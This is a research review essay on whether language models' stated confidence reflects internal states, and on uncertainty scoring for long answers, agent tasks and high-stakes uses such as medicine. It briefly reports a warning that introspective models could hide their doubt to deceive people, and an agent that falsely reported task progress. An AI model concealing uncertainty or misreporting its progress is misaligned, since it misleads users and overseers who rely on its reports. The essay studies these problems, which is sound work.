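*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, October 2026) looked for internal signs that a model's report is grounded. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine. Each character had hidden weights for five attributes, including noise and price. The training data showed only which choices were right, and the researchers later asked the model to state the weights.

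The model learned to make choices that fit the hidden weights well before it could accurately report the weights it was using. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden weights, but only about 0.25 with the weights it stated. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never trained on stating the weights.

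The researchers then trained 32 new pairs of models from these two checkpoints and measured which parts of each network mattered for choosing and for reporting. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others. This suggests that accurate reports draw on the same internal representations as the choices. But every accurate model came from the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one from the earlier, so the gap in similarity could also reflect some other difference between the checkpoints.

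### Does asking change the state?

Asking a model about its internal state might change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters rate their happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness from 0 to 9 during conversations. They compared each rating with a measure of the same state in the model's activations. Where the two were positively and significantly related, the activation measure explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings when taken after the question, but only 2.0% when taken before it.

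The question shifted the measured state by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much. Steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations) changed the ratings as expected in 25 of 32 cases. The ratings therefore had some internal cause, but mostly not the state the researchers wanted to measure.

Confidence may be less vulnerable to this problem because later text can't change the activations at earlier tokens in these networks. If a confidence signal forms when the answer ends, it stays intact while the model processes the question about confidence.

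### When does a model compute its confidence?

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (March 2026) found evidence of an internal confidence signal in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, which focused on Gemma 3 27B. A model could work out its confidence only when asked, or work it out as the answer ends and retrieve the result later. To tell these apart, the researchers studied the line break just after the answer, where the model has processed the question and answer but not the request for a rating.

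Adding a high-confidence direction to the activations at the line break raised the model's later confidence rating, and adding a low-confidence direction lowered it. Making the same change one token later had no effect. Copying the line break's activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one also lowered the rating, even though the question and answer stayed the same.

In another experiment, the researchers blocked the flow of information between tokens. With a short prompt, blocking the final token before the rating from reading the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking it from reading the line break changed about 21%. With the original, longer prompt, blocking access to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the signal had already spread to other tokens. The researchers conclude that the model produces its stated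 confidence mainly through retrieval in these settings, but that this may not be the only way.

The stored signal also contains more than token probabilities, which explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and in the reasoning model Magistral Small. In Magistral, disrupting the line break alone had little effect, because its reasoning text carried similar information.

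These experiments are good evidence of a causal link between an internal state and stated confidence, but they do not establish privileged access. The researchers gave the model its earlier answer as text, which produces the same activations at the line break as writing the answer would. Another model could read the same question and answer and form its own judgement. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process counts as introspection in a stronger sense.

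### What the number leaves out

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether the stored signal also helps a model detect its errors. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, stated its confidence, and then judged whether each answer was correct. It got 75.5% of the questions right. It judged 98% of its right answers to be correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

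Among the wrong answers, activations at the line break predicted which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.958) better than the best combination of stated confidence and other visible signals did (0.715). The paper concludes that the model's activations contain more information about its accuracy than the model reports. But the test measured how well activations predicted the model's next judgement rather than whether the answer was right, so it is only indirect evidence for that conclusion.

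A more direct test involved predicting which answers would be right after the model changed an initially wrong answer. Predictions from the activations reached an AUROC of 0.614, compared with 0.475 for predictions from the visible signals. On this evidence, the activations seem to hold only a little information that is missing from the model's report.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

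Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, also published in March, make the stronger claim that models have good information about their accuracy but don't use it when they state their confidence as a number. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They prompted each model only to solve a problem, and found the direction in its activations that best predicted how often it succeeded over 50 attempts. Separately, they prompted it only for a confidence rating, and found the direction that best predicted the rating.

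They compared the two directions, *a* and *b*, by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Qwen2.5 7B, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space with several thousand dimensions would also have a cosine near zero, so the result means the directions are unrelated, not opposed. Comparing ten directions for each property gave a similar result.

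The two scores can still be correlated when their directions are perpendicular. Suppose one score depends only on the first of two activations and the other only on the second. The directions have a cosine of zero, but if the two activations have a correlation of 0.5, so do the scores. Stated confidence can therefore carry some information about accuracy even if the model computes it from a different direction.

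Miao and Ungar also report that the two directions become opposed when the model solves a problem and rates its confidence in the same reply. Using a different method to find the directions, they measured a cosine of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it did both. They attribute this to interference from reasoning. But their combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The cause must therefore be the prompt or the task ahead, not written reasoning.

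In one experiment, an external classifier estimated each model's chance of success from its activations, and the model's stated confidence was then steered towards that estimate. On mathematics problems, this reduced calibration error from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The result shows that the activations contain useful information about accuracy, but not that the models can access it themselves, because the classifier chose the target for each question. An operator could display the classifier's estimate instead of steering the model.

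### Do the two findings conflict?

Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as sophisticated self-evaluation, while Miao and Ungar describe it as largely detached from accuracy. Their measurements are compatible because Kumaran and colleagues investigated what causes the stated number, and a stored signal can cause it without being the best available predictor of accuracy. In their study, Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, so it was informative but far from perfect.

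The studies also measured confidence at different times. Miao and Ungar's models rated their chance of solving a problem they had not attempted, whereas Gemma rated an answer it had already given. A model can check an answer against the question only after producing it. A direct comparison would use the same model and questions, and find both directions at the line break after the answer. If the directions were still unrelated there, stated confidence would depend on the wrong signal even when the model had a finished answer to check.

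### Can a model predict its own errors better than an outsider?

Privileged access to its internal state should give a model an advantage over an equally informed outsider, but the comparisons described earlier, such as the one by Xiao and colleagues, found little or none.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide an advantage of using a model's own activations, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. They trained classifiers to predict whether Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 9B would answer correctly, using either that model's own activations on the question or another model's. Over the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. On those questions, signs that one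 model would succeed also predicted the other's success.

On the questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% in all nine factual comparisons but none in mathematics. Adding the larger Qwen3-32B did not change the overall pattern. One explanation is that success on a factual question depends on whether the particular model learned the fact, while any capable model can detect how difficult a mathematics problem is.

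The test probably exaggerates the advantage of using a model's own activations. On questions where only one model is right, anything in the outsider's activations that predicts its own success predicts the other model's failure. But this can happen only if activations contain information specific to each model, so the test still supports a weaker version of the finding. The finding is also about classifiers that use activations, and the models may not use the same information when they state a confidence.

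### What follows for trust

A confidence score can be useful without reflecting the model's internal state. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on records of which answers from eight models were correct. It then predicted whether answers from Qwen3-32B, which was not one of the eight, were correct, without access to that model's activations. Its calibration error was 0.029, compared with 0.073 for Qwen3-32B's own probabilities. If the goal is only to catch errors, the score to use is whichever works best on labelled answers, whatever its source.

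Introspection would matter more where no suitable labels exist. Stated confidence based on how hard a topic looks may fail on a new topic, while confidence based on whether the model recalled the particular fact might still work. Introspective reports can still be wrong. Gemma's judgements of its trivia answers had a demonstrated internal cause, and its rejections were worth acting on because more than 80% of the rejected answers were wrong. But its approval added little, since about 18% of the answers it confirmed were also wrong, compared with an error rate of 24.5% before any check.

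A report with an internal cause may still not be candid. When Llama rated mathematics problems without solving them, steering moved its average stated confidence from 45% to as high as 86% or as low as 18%. Training could also change what a model reports without changing what it can detect. Lindsey warns that better introspection might help a model deceive people, since a model that can detect its own doubt could hide it. The experiments on confidence did not test for deliberate concealment. Comparing the mechanisms behind an answer and a report might eventually help detect concealment. Atkinson and colleagues made this comparison for preferences but have not applied their test to confidence.

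## How should uncertainty be measured in long answers and multi-step tasks?

A long answer needs a score for each claim, because one score for the whole text doesn't show which part to check. A multi-step task needs a forecast of whether the whole task will succeed, which can't be determined from scores for the separate steps alone. Researchers have recently tested such forecasts made by agents, models that use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out multi-step tasks. The agents were usually overconfident, and how well their forecasts separated success from failure depended heavily on the kind of task.

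### Scoring each claim

Suppose two short biographies of Selma Lagerlöf contain five claims each. In the first, four claims have a calibrated confidence of 0.95 and the fifth, a date, has 0.40. In the second, every claim has 0.84. Both average 0.84, so the average alone can't distinguish them. But if errors are independent, checking the date in the first biography and correcting it if needed raises the chance that the whole text is right from 33% to 81%. Doing the same for one claim in the second raises it only from 42% to 50%.

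Like the conformal filters described earlier, claim-level methods split a text into claims and score each one. Researchers test these methods by checking every claim against a source. A user can combine the scores into one number for the whole text. The average gives the expected share of correct claims, the product gives the chance that all are correct if errors are independent, and the lowest score shows which claim to check first. Errors in a biography are probably not independent, because a model that has confused Lagerlöf with another writer will get several claims wrong.

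Most methods split an answer into claims by having a language model rewrite it as a list, which takes at least as much computation as writing the answer did and can give a different list each time. In *MUCH*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) instead use a fixed rule. A new claim starts at every punctuation mark or common function word, such as "the" or "was", unless the word before it was also one. This adds only 0.2% to the time the model needs to write its answers.

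By this rule, "The first woman to win the Nobel Prize in Literature was Grazia Deledda" has five claims: "The first woman", "to win", "the Nobel Prize", "in Literature" and "was Grazia Deledda". The rule isolates the error in the last claim, but the other four only repeat the question. A model gives repeated words high probabilities, so such claims may make estimators look better at separating true claims from false ones than they are.

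### What MUCH found

Dentan and colleagues collected answers to about 800 factual questions in English, French, Spanish and German from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (two Llamas, a Ministral and a Gemma). GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each labelled every claim using a Wikipedia page. The researchers kept only the answers where the two judges agreed on every claim, which left 4,873 answers with 20,751 claims. About 60% of the answers contained at least one false claim.

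| Estimator | AUROC | Added time, as a share of writing time |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.772 | 124% |
| Relevance-weighted probability (SAR) | 0.746 | 22% |
| Token entropy | 0.737 | 0.5% |
| Probability of the chosen token | 0.732 | 0.5% |

The best method scored 0.04 higher than the simplest one but more than doubled the computing time. With a threshold that flagged 10% of the true claims, it caught 48% of the false ones. Roughly 30% of the claims in an average answer were false, so about a third of the claims it flagged would be true.

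Two people checked the labels on 200 of the answers and agreed with the judges nearly as well as with each other. The choice of answers is a bigger weakness. They averaged only about 25 tokens, so MUCH tests short answers with several parts more than it tests long ones. The filter also removed the longest answers, because every extra claim gives the judges another chance to disagree. The discarded answers had about 8.5 claims each, compared with 4.3 for the rest. (The paper gives 5.3 claims for the discarded answers, but that is the average for all answers before filtering.) On the long factual answers described earlier, claim-conditioned probability had an AUROC of only 0.62. Nobody can repeat the comparison on most leading commercial models, because these methods need token probabilities.

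### Where uncertainty enters a task

Suppose a reader asks a library's ordering agent for "the Lagerlöf novel for Friday's reading group". The request is uncertain if two groups reading different Lagerlöf novels meet on Friday. The tool results are uncertain because a bookseller's website may show old stock figures. The environment is uncertain because the agent sees only part of the library's database, and a colleague may already have ordered the book. Earlier actions also matter, because an agent that picks the wrong novel at the start can carry out every later step perfectly and still fail.

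Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, put these sources into one formula. With $A_i$ for the agent's action at step *i*, $O_i$ for what it observes afterwards and $E_i$ for the state of the environment, including the record of past steps,

$$U(\text{task}) = U(\text{request}) + \sum_i \big[U(A_i \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}) + U(O_i \mid A_i, E_i)\big]$$

If *U* is entropy, this sum is the exact entropy of the whole course of the task. But, as with single answers, low entropy doesn't mean the agent is likely to succeed. Suppose the two novels are equally likely, and one agent always orders the more famous one without asking. Its choice has zero entropy, but it is right only half the time. A second agent asks the reader which group they belong to and is nearly always right. The reader's two possible replies are equally likely, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69,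 to the sum, so the more accurate agent gets the higher uncertainty score.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that adding up or averaging step scores ignores the information an agent gains by asking and checking, and they call for methods that treat these actions differently from others. Tests on single answers can't show this benefit because they score the first reply and count a clarifying question as a failure to answer.

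They also averaged existing scores over whole runs on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. The averages predicted success with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.69. The telecom results for Kimi mean little because it solved 96.5% of those tasks, leaving about four failures if it attempted all 114.

### From steps to a task

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of success, and one failed step ruins the whole task. If errors are independent, the agent succeeds 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of the time. If no two errors ever fall in the same attempt, they spoil 20 × 2% = 40% of attempts, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time. If all the errors fall in the same 2% of attempts, it succeeds 98% of the time. In general, with $p_i$ for the reliability of step *i*,

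$$\max\Big(0,\ 1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i)\Big) \le P(\text{all steps right}) \le \min_i p_i$$

Two tasks can have the same perfectly calibrated step scores but very different chances of being completed. By the product rule, multiplying the scores gives the exact chance of completing the task only if each score assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded, which most estimators don't do.

Checking also raises the chance of success. If the agent tests its work after each step and repairs half of its errors, each step becomes 99% reliable, and the chance of completing the task rises from 67% to 82%, assuming errors are independent.

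There is little good evidence on how agents' errors are related. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents report which stage of a τ²-bench task they had reached, and compared the reports with the true state of the environment. Three models got every mid-task report wrong in 44% to 67% of the runs with at least two such reports. The paper describes these errors as clustered, but two of the three models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, were right in only 6% to 12% of their mid-task reports. At that accuracy, and with about six reports per run, independent errors would produce all-wrong runs about as often.

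### Do agents foresee their own failures?

Instead of combining step scores, one can ask the agent how likely it is to finish the task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A separate copy of the same model made each forecast and could read the code but not run it. The forecast values for before the task and after a search for bugs were calculated by adding the reported overconfidence to the true success rate.

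| Model | Actual success | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | After | After searching for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

The forecasts also ranked the tasks poorly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64 before the task and 0.51 to 0.58 after it. Each model had only 22 to 35 successes, too few to establish whether forecasts are better before or after the task. During the task, confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. At the 75% point, Claude's average forecast was fairly close to its real success rate, but its AUROC was 0.52.

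Telling the forecaster to look for bugs lowered its confidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell equally for good and bad solutions, so ordinary recalibration would have helped at least as much. For the other two models, it fell more for bad solutions, though the difference could be due to chance.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had earlier asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models for a forecast after every tool call on a different set of 499 programming tasks. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. The models were judging their own work, which may explain why the Sonnet models' confidence rose while the separate forecasters used by Kaddour and colleagues became less confident.

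Results were better on research tasks, but only at the end of a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, answer hard questions by searching the web. Stated confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, but no AUROC exceeded 0.60 halfway through. Early confidence often concerned a line of search that the agent later dropped for another, a switch that occurred in 87% of runs on one benchmark. Restarting runs that ended with low confidence worked better than intervening midway.

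The contrast with programming probably arises because a research agent can check whether a person it has found fits every clue in the question, while a programming agent can't see the hidden tests that decide whether its code passes. Training may make early warnings more useful. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training a weak agent's step-by-step confidence on final outcomes turned it into a reliable early signal.

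The newest models do better, but they are still overconfident. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 simulated household tasks. The models forecast which parts of each task they would complete, and only exact forecasts counted as right. AUROC was 0.72 to 0.87 before the task and 0.69 to 0.86 after it. Some of this success probably comes only from recognising hard tasks, because the tasks ranged from simple gestures to long chores. Calibration error after the task was still between 0.09 and 0.35.

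Mistakes about single steps also make the forecasts less accurate. In one run, the agent dropped a piece of bread, concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread, and reported progress. When models revised their forecasts after a false report of progress, the share of the task they expected to complete rose by 31 percentage points on average, and the forecasts' accuracy fell by 27.

But models aren't always overconfident. In the study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were right in 74% to 100% of their mid-task reports but in only 48% to 64% of their reports after the task was complete. All the wrong reports after completion named an earlier stage. The models may have read "completed" as meaning that the customer's problem was solved, which isn't true when the correct action is to transfer the customer to a person.

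*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released since 2024, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by asking them for their confidence after each task. Recent models were better calibrated. They were also better at giving higher confidence to tasks they had completed correctly than to tasks they had failed, but only in customer service, not in general research and file handling.

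### What a benchmark would have to record

Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found that only four label every turn. A benchmark for uncertainty would need to record the true state of the environment after each step and whether the step advanced the task, changed nothing or undid earlier work. EmbodiedMonitor records all this and deliberately makes some actions fail, but its agents cannot ask a user questions. A fuller benchmark would include ambiguous requests and record the resources each question or check used and what the agent learned from it.

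A test of uncertainty in multi-step tasks would also need forecasts from before, during and after the task, collected without disturbing the work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tests how well agents predict and control their running time, collects forecasts in separate sessions because asking in the same turn as the task could change how long the agent works. Later questions are put to copies of the finished session. The answer key needs checking too, because an agent looks overconfident when the key marks its correct work as wrong. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of 50 airline tasks for this reason, and calibration improved for most models.

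One run per task shows whether the agent succeeded, but not how likely it was to succeed. Repeating the task from the start estimates the agent's chance of success before its first step. To test a forecast made partway through, evaluators would have to save the state at that point and let the agent continue from it many times. If the true chance of success were 50%, an estimate from 20 continuations would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Running 20 continuations from each of five saved points in 100 tasks would take 10,000 partial runs.

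## Can confidence scores be relied on in high-stakes decisions?

Confidence scores can help reviewers decide which cases to check first. There is little evidence so far that reviewers can safely use them to decide which cases to leave unchecked. That use would require accurate scores at the top of the scale, where errors are rare and hard to measure.

### When should a system answer?

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points, and abstaining scores 0. Answering then has a positive expected score only when the chance *p* of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). The same rule applies to a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers, but in high-stakes decisions *c* stands for actual harm. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when *p* is above 0.90.

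Suppose a correct decision gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. Whether to rely on the model then depends on its true chance of being right, which the operator doesn't know. A case with a confidence score of 0.95 appears to be worth 0.95 − 9 × 0.05, or +0.5 points. If the true chance is 0.80, it is worth 0.80 − 9 × 0.20, or −1.0. A score that was accurate in testing can start to overstate the chance of being right when the model is used on different kinds of cases.

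Abstention is seldom free either, because someone else has to handle the case and may also get it wrong. If the reviewer is right with probability *q* and each review costs *d* points, the system should answer when

$$p > q - \frac{d}{1+c}$$

If a reviewer is right 97% of the time, the review cost is 0.2 and *c* = 9, the threshold is 0.95. As the harm from an error grows, the review cost matters less, and the system should answer only if it is more reliable than the reviewer. The operator therefore needs to know reviewers' accuracy on the doubtful cases, which is probably lower than their average accuracy.

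### How many cases would show that a system is safe?

Suppose a hospital wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the answers it accepts without review are wrong. If the error rate is *ε*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

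The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The hospital would need about 3,000 cases with no errors, or about 4,700 with one error.

Only accepted answers count toward the test, and they must come from the hospital's own patients. If the system accepts 40% of cases, 3,000 accepted answers require 7,500 cases. If the people who check the answers miss a fifth of the errors, the test needs 3,750 accepted answers instead of 3,000. A safe system can also fail by chance, since one with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of producing 3,000 accepted answers without an error. Conformal guarantees don't remove the need for this testing, because they hold on average across cases and require calibration data that match the deployment.

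### Tests in medicine

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) measured confident errors on 500 questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. It counted a wrong answer as unsafe if the model's stated confidence was above 0.8. A second test replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted any other choice as wrong. The third column below is calculated from the first two.

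| Model | Accuracy | Confident errors, share of all questions | Confident errors, share of all errors | Confident errors with the right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 3.4% | 20% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 18.0% | 83% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 24.8% | 84% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 22.2% | 89% | 82.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 49.8% | 99% | 76.0% |

Rejecting answers with a confidence score below 0.8 would have caught about 80% of GPT-5's errors but almost none of Mistral's. The study doesn't report how many correct answers this would also have rejected. The number could be large for GPT-5, since its average confidence was only 0.81.

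When the right option was removed, GPT-5 chose "insufficient information" on 19% of questions, half as often as GPT-4o. But its average confidence fell to 0.69, so a confidence cut-off would still have stopped most of its wrong answers. A model's abstention rate and its stated confidence are therefore separate signals, and an operator may need to test both. The figure of 82.8% for Llama is doubtful, because the study also reports that Llama chose a wrong option on only 79.8% of these questions.

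Two of the study's criticisms are too harsh. When prompts warned that clinical details might be missing, the models were reasonable to stay confident, because the questions hadn't changed and accuracy barely moved. The study counts this as a failure. The replacement option also described the problem poorly, because a question can contain all the necessary information and still lack the right option. The accurate reply would then be "none of these".

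Exam questions supply all the facts at once, but clinicians often have to decide whether to ask for more. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested three newer models (Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra) on 50 synthetic patients, each presented at four levels of completeness. The models could diagnose, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. They did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. Even after seeing every available fact, Qwen asked for more half the time, Gemini 6% of the time and GPT 2%.

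Yang and Wu also ran Qwen with only two choices, diagnosing or abstaining, and it made 105 right diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. With all three choices, the reported changes imply 78 right and 30 wrong, so the share of its diagnoses that were wrong rose from 23% to 28%. At *c* = 9, the two versions would score −183 and −192 points, while sending every case to a clinician would score zero if referral carried no penalty. The better version breaks even only if the penalty for a wrong diagnosis is at most about 3.3 times the benefit of a right one. These results concern the model's choice of action, and a cut-off on a separate confidence score might do better.

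Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that language models behaved more safely on medical multiple-choice questions when given an explicit option to abstain, while using larger models or more advanced prompts helped little.

None of these three studies tested decisions about real patients. Doctronic, a company that sells an AI health assistant, describes a comparison involving real patients in its proposal to the state of Utah, which is included in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). In 500 remote urgent-care appointments, the system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The proposal also reports no clinical hallucinations, but zero in 500 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%. The comparison measured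 agreement with clinicians and did not test a confidence score.

### Evidence from finance

There is even less direct evidence in finance. *The Confidence Equation* (Journal of Management Studies) describes six studies in which people rated companies' credit with help from an AI. Over three sessions, their own first estimates moved closer to the AI's suggestions, and their overall accuracy improved. This shows that experience with an AI can help people make better financial judgements, but the studies did not measure how often a language model is confidently wrong.

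The credit tests in ProbabilityBench measured language models' probabilities for invented companies. Published tests of stated confidence on real loan decisions or legal cases appear rare. A bank or law firm therefore can't rely on a published figure for how often a model is wrong when it states high confidence, and would have to measure this itself.

### What do people do with a stated confidence?

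Showing no confidence score also affects how people judge an answer. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people read a statement without a hedge as a confident one. An accurate score can correct that impression, but an inaccurate one can make it worse.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each piece of advice was labelled with high, medium or low confidence. When right advice was labelled high and wrong advice low, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. When those labels were reversed, it rose by only 2 points. People tended to follow wrong advice given with high confidence and reject right advice given with low confidence.

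In the group given helpful labels, which the study calls "calibrated", every answer marked "high" was right. A truly calibrated system gives some wrong answers with high confidence, and people did badly in those cases. The 20-point gain is therefore the benefit of labels that are always right, and a real confidence score would help less.

Users may learn to correct for a biased score. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's confidence in 50 answers about moving dots and asked whether each answer was right. With an overconfident AI, people's judgements improved from 55% correct in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. But when higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern.

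Li and Steyvers modelled what people believe with a straight line in log-odds. If *s* is the stated confidence and *v* the chance that a person gives the AI of being right,

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Before any feedback, the average values were *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. A person with these values reads a stated 50% as about 65%, and a stated 95% as about 93%. So people start by taking high confidence almost at face value, then adjust how they interpret the scores as they see which answers are right.

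This learning would be much slower in most high-stakes work. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, and people found out immediately. If a medical system is wrong in 1% of the cases it accepts, a clinician who sees 50 of those cases has a 61% chance of encountering no errors. The consequences of a bad prescription may also take months to appear.

A confidence score can also affect how sure people are of their own judgement. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's stated confidence. This weakens human review as a safeguard, because a reviewer who has seen a confident answer may no longer judge it independently.

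### Should evaluation measure the joint decision?

In *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should judge uncertainty methods by whether they improve people's decisions. They reviewed 40 methods whose stated purpose was to help users, and the 22 benchmarks used in at least two of the papers on these methods. Seventeen of the benchmarks tested question answering or common sense, and none involved a decision with serious consequences. Of the 19 methods that learn from labelled data, only 10 came with a test under distribution shift.

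Devic and colleagues propose comparing people who receive advice with a confidence score, people who receive the same advice without one, and people who work alone. Ordinary metrics can miss whether a score improves decisions. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right, and its 10 errors are all among the 20 cases with the lowest scores, which go to a doctor. If the doctor gets all 20 right, overall accuracy rises to 100%. If the doctor gets the same 10 cases wrong as the AI, it stays at 90%. The AI's calibration and AUROC are the same in both situations, although the score is useful only in the first.

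Devic and colleagues argue that a failed deployment costs more than such trials. They are answering the objection that trials are slow and expensive, while benchmarks let researchers compare many methods quickly. They cite a sepsis warning tool, made by the health software company Epic, that performed poorly in use. Clinicians came to trust it so little that they tried to keep it out of their decisions. The tool was not a language model, but the example shows that a bad score can also make people ignore later warnings.

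Researchers can use benchmarks to eliminate bad methods before running an expensive trial, because a score that cannot rank answers on a benchmark of the right task is unlikely to help a doctor. Devic and colleagues also limit their argument to scores that people see. If software uses the score to route cases, researchers still need to test the whole process, including the reviewers, but they don't need to study how people interpret the number.

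### What do regulators require?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets accuracy and disclosure duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and Articles 13 and 15 require the provider to state that level, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires a design that helps human overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These duties concern the accuracy of the system as a whole and do not require a confidence score for each answer.

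The duties do not apply yet because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment and employment (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For high-risk AI built into regulated products, which in the original Act included many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028 (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). According to Danish Standards, one reason for the delay was to give companies technical standards before the duties begin. Those standards could still include calibration tests, which the Act itself doesn't mention.

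Guidance on medical devices comes closer to what Devic and colleagues want. In October 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain published ten principles for machine learning in these devices. One is to focus on how well the person and the AI perform together, and another is to give users clear information about performance in relevant subgroups and about known limitations. The principles are not binding, predate today's chat models and don't call for a confidence score with each output.

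Utah has gone further than most places in letting AI act without prior approval. The state temporarily waives some licensing rules for three companies, which must start with full physician review. Doctronic's and Legion's renewal systems can only continue existing prescriptions, while Nolla Health's acne system can issue new ones. The Nolla figures come from *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The last column applies the 3/*n* rule to all cases physicians would review before the system moves to random checks.

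| System | Task | Physician reviews before issue | Physician reviews afterwards | Upper bound on the error rate if reviewers find no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of nearly 200 common drugs | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 | 0.24% |
| Legion | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | 0.24% |
| Nolla | New acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th | 0.6% |

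Even a perfect record would therefore not show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, and Utah does not require a perfect record. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The system could pass with nine disagreements in those 1,000, which would put the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate at about 1.6%. Many disagreements may be harmless, and some may be the physician's mistake. But agreement could overstate safety if physicians see the system's decision before making their own.

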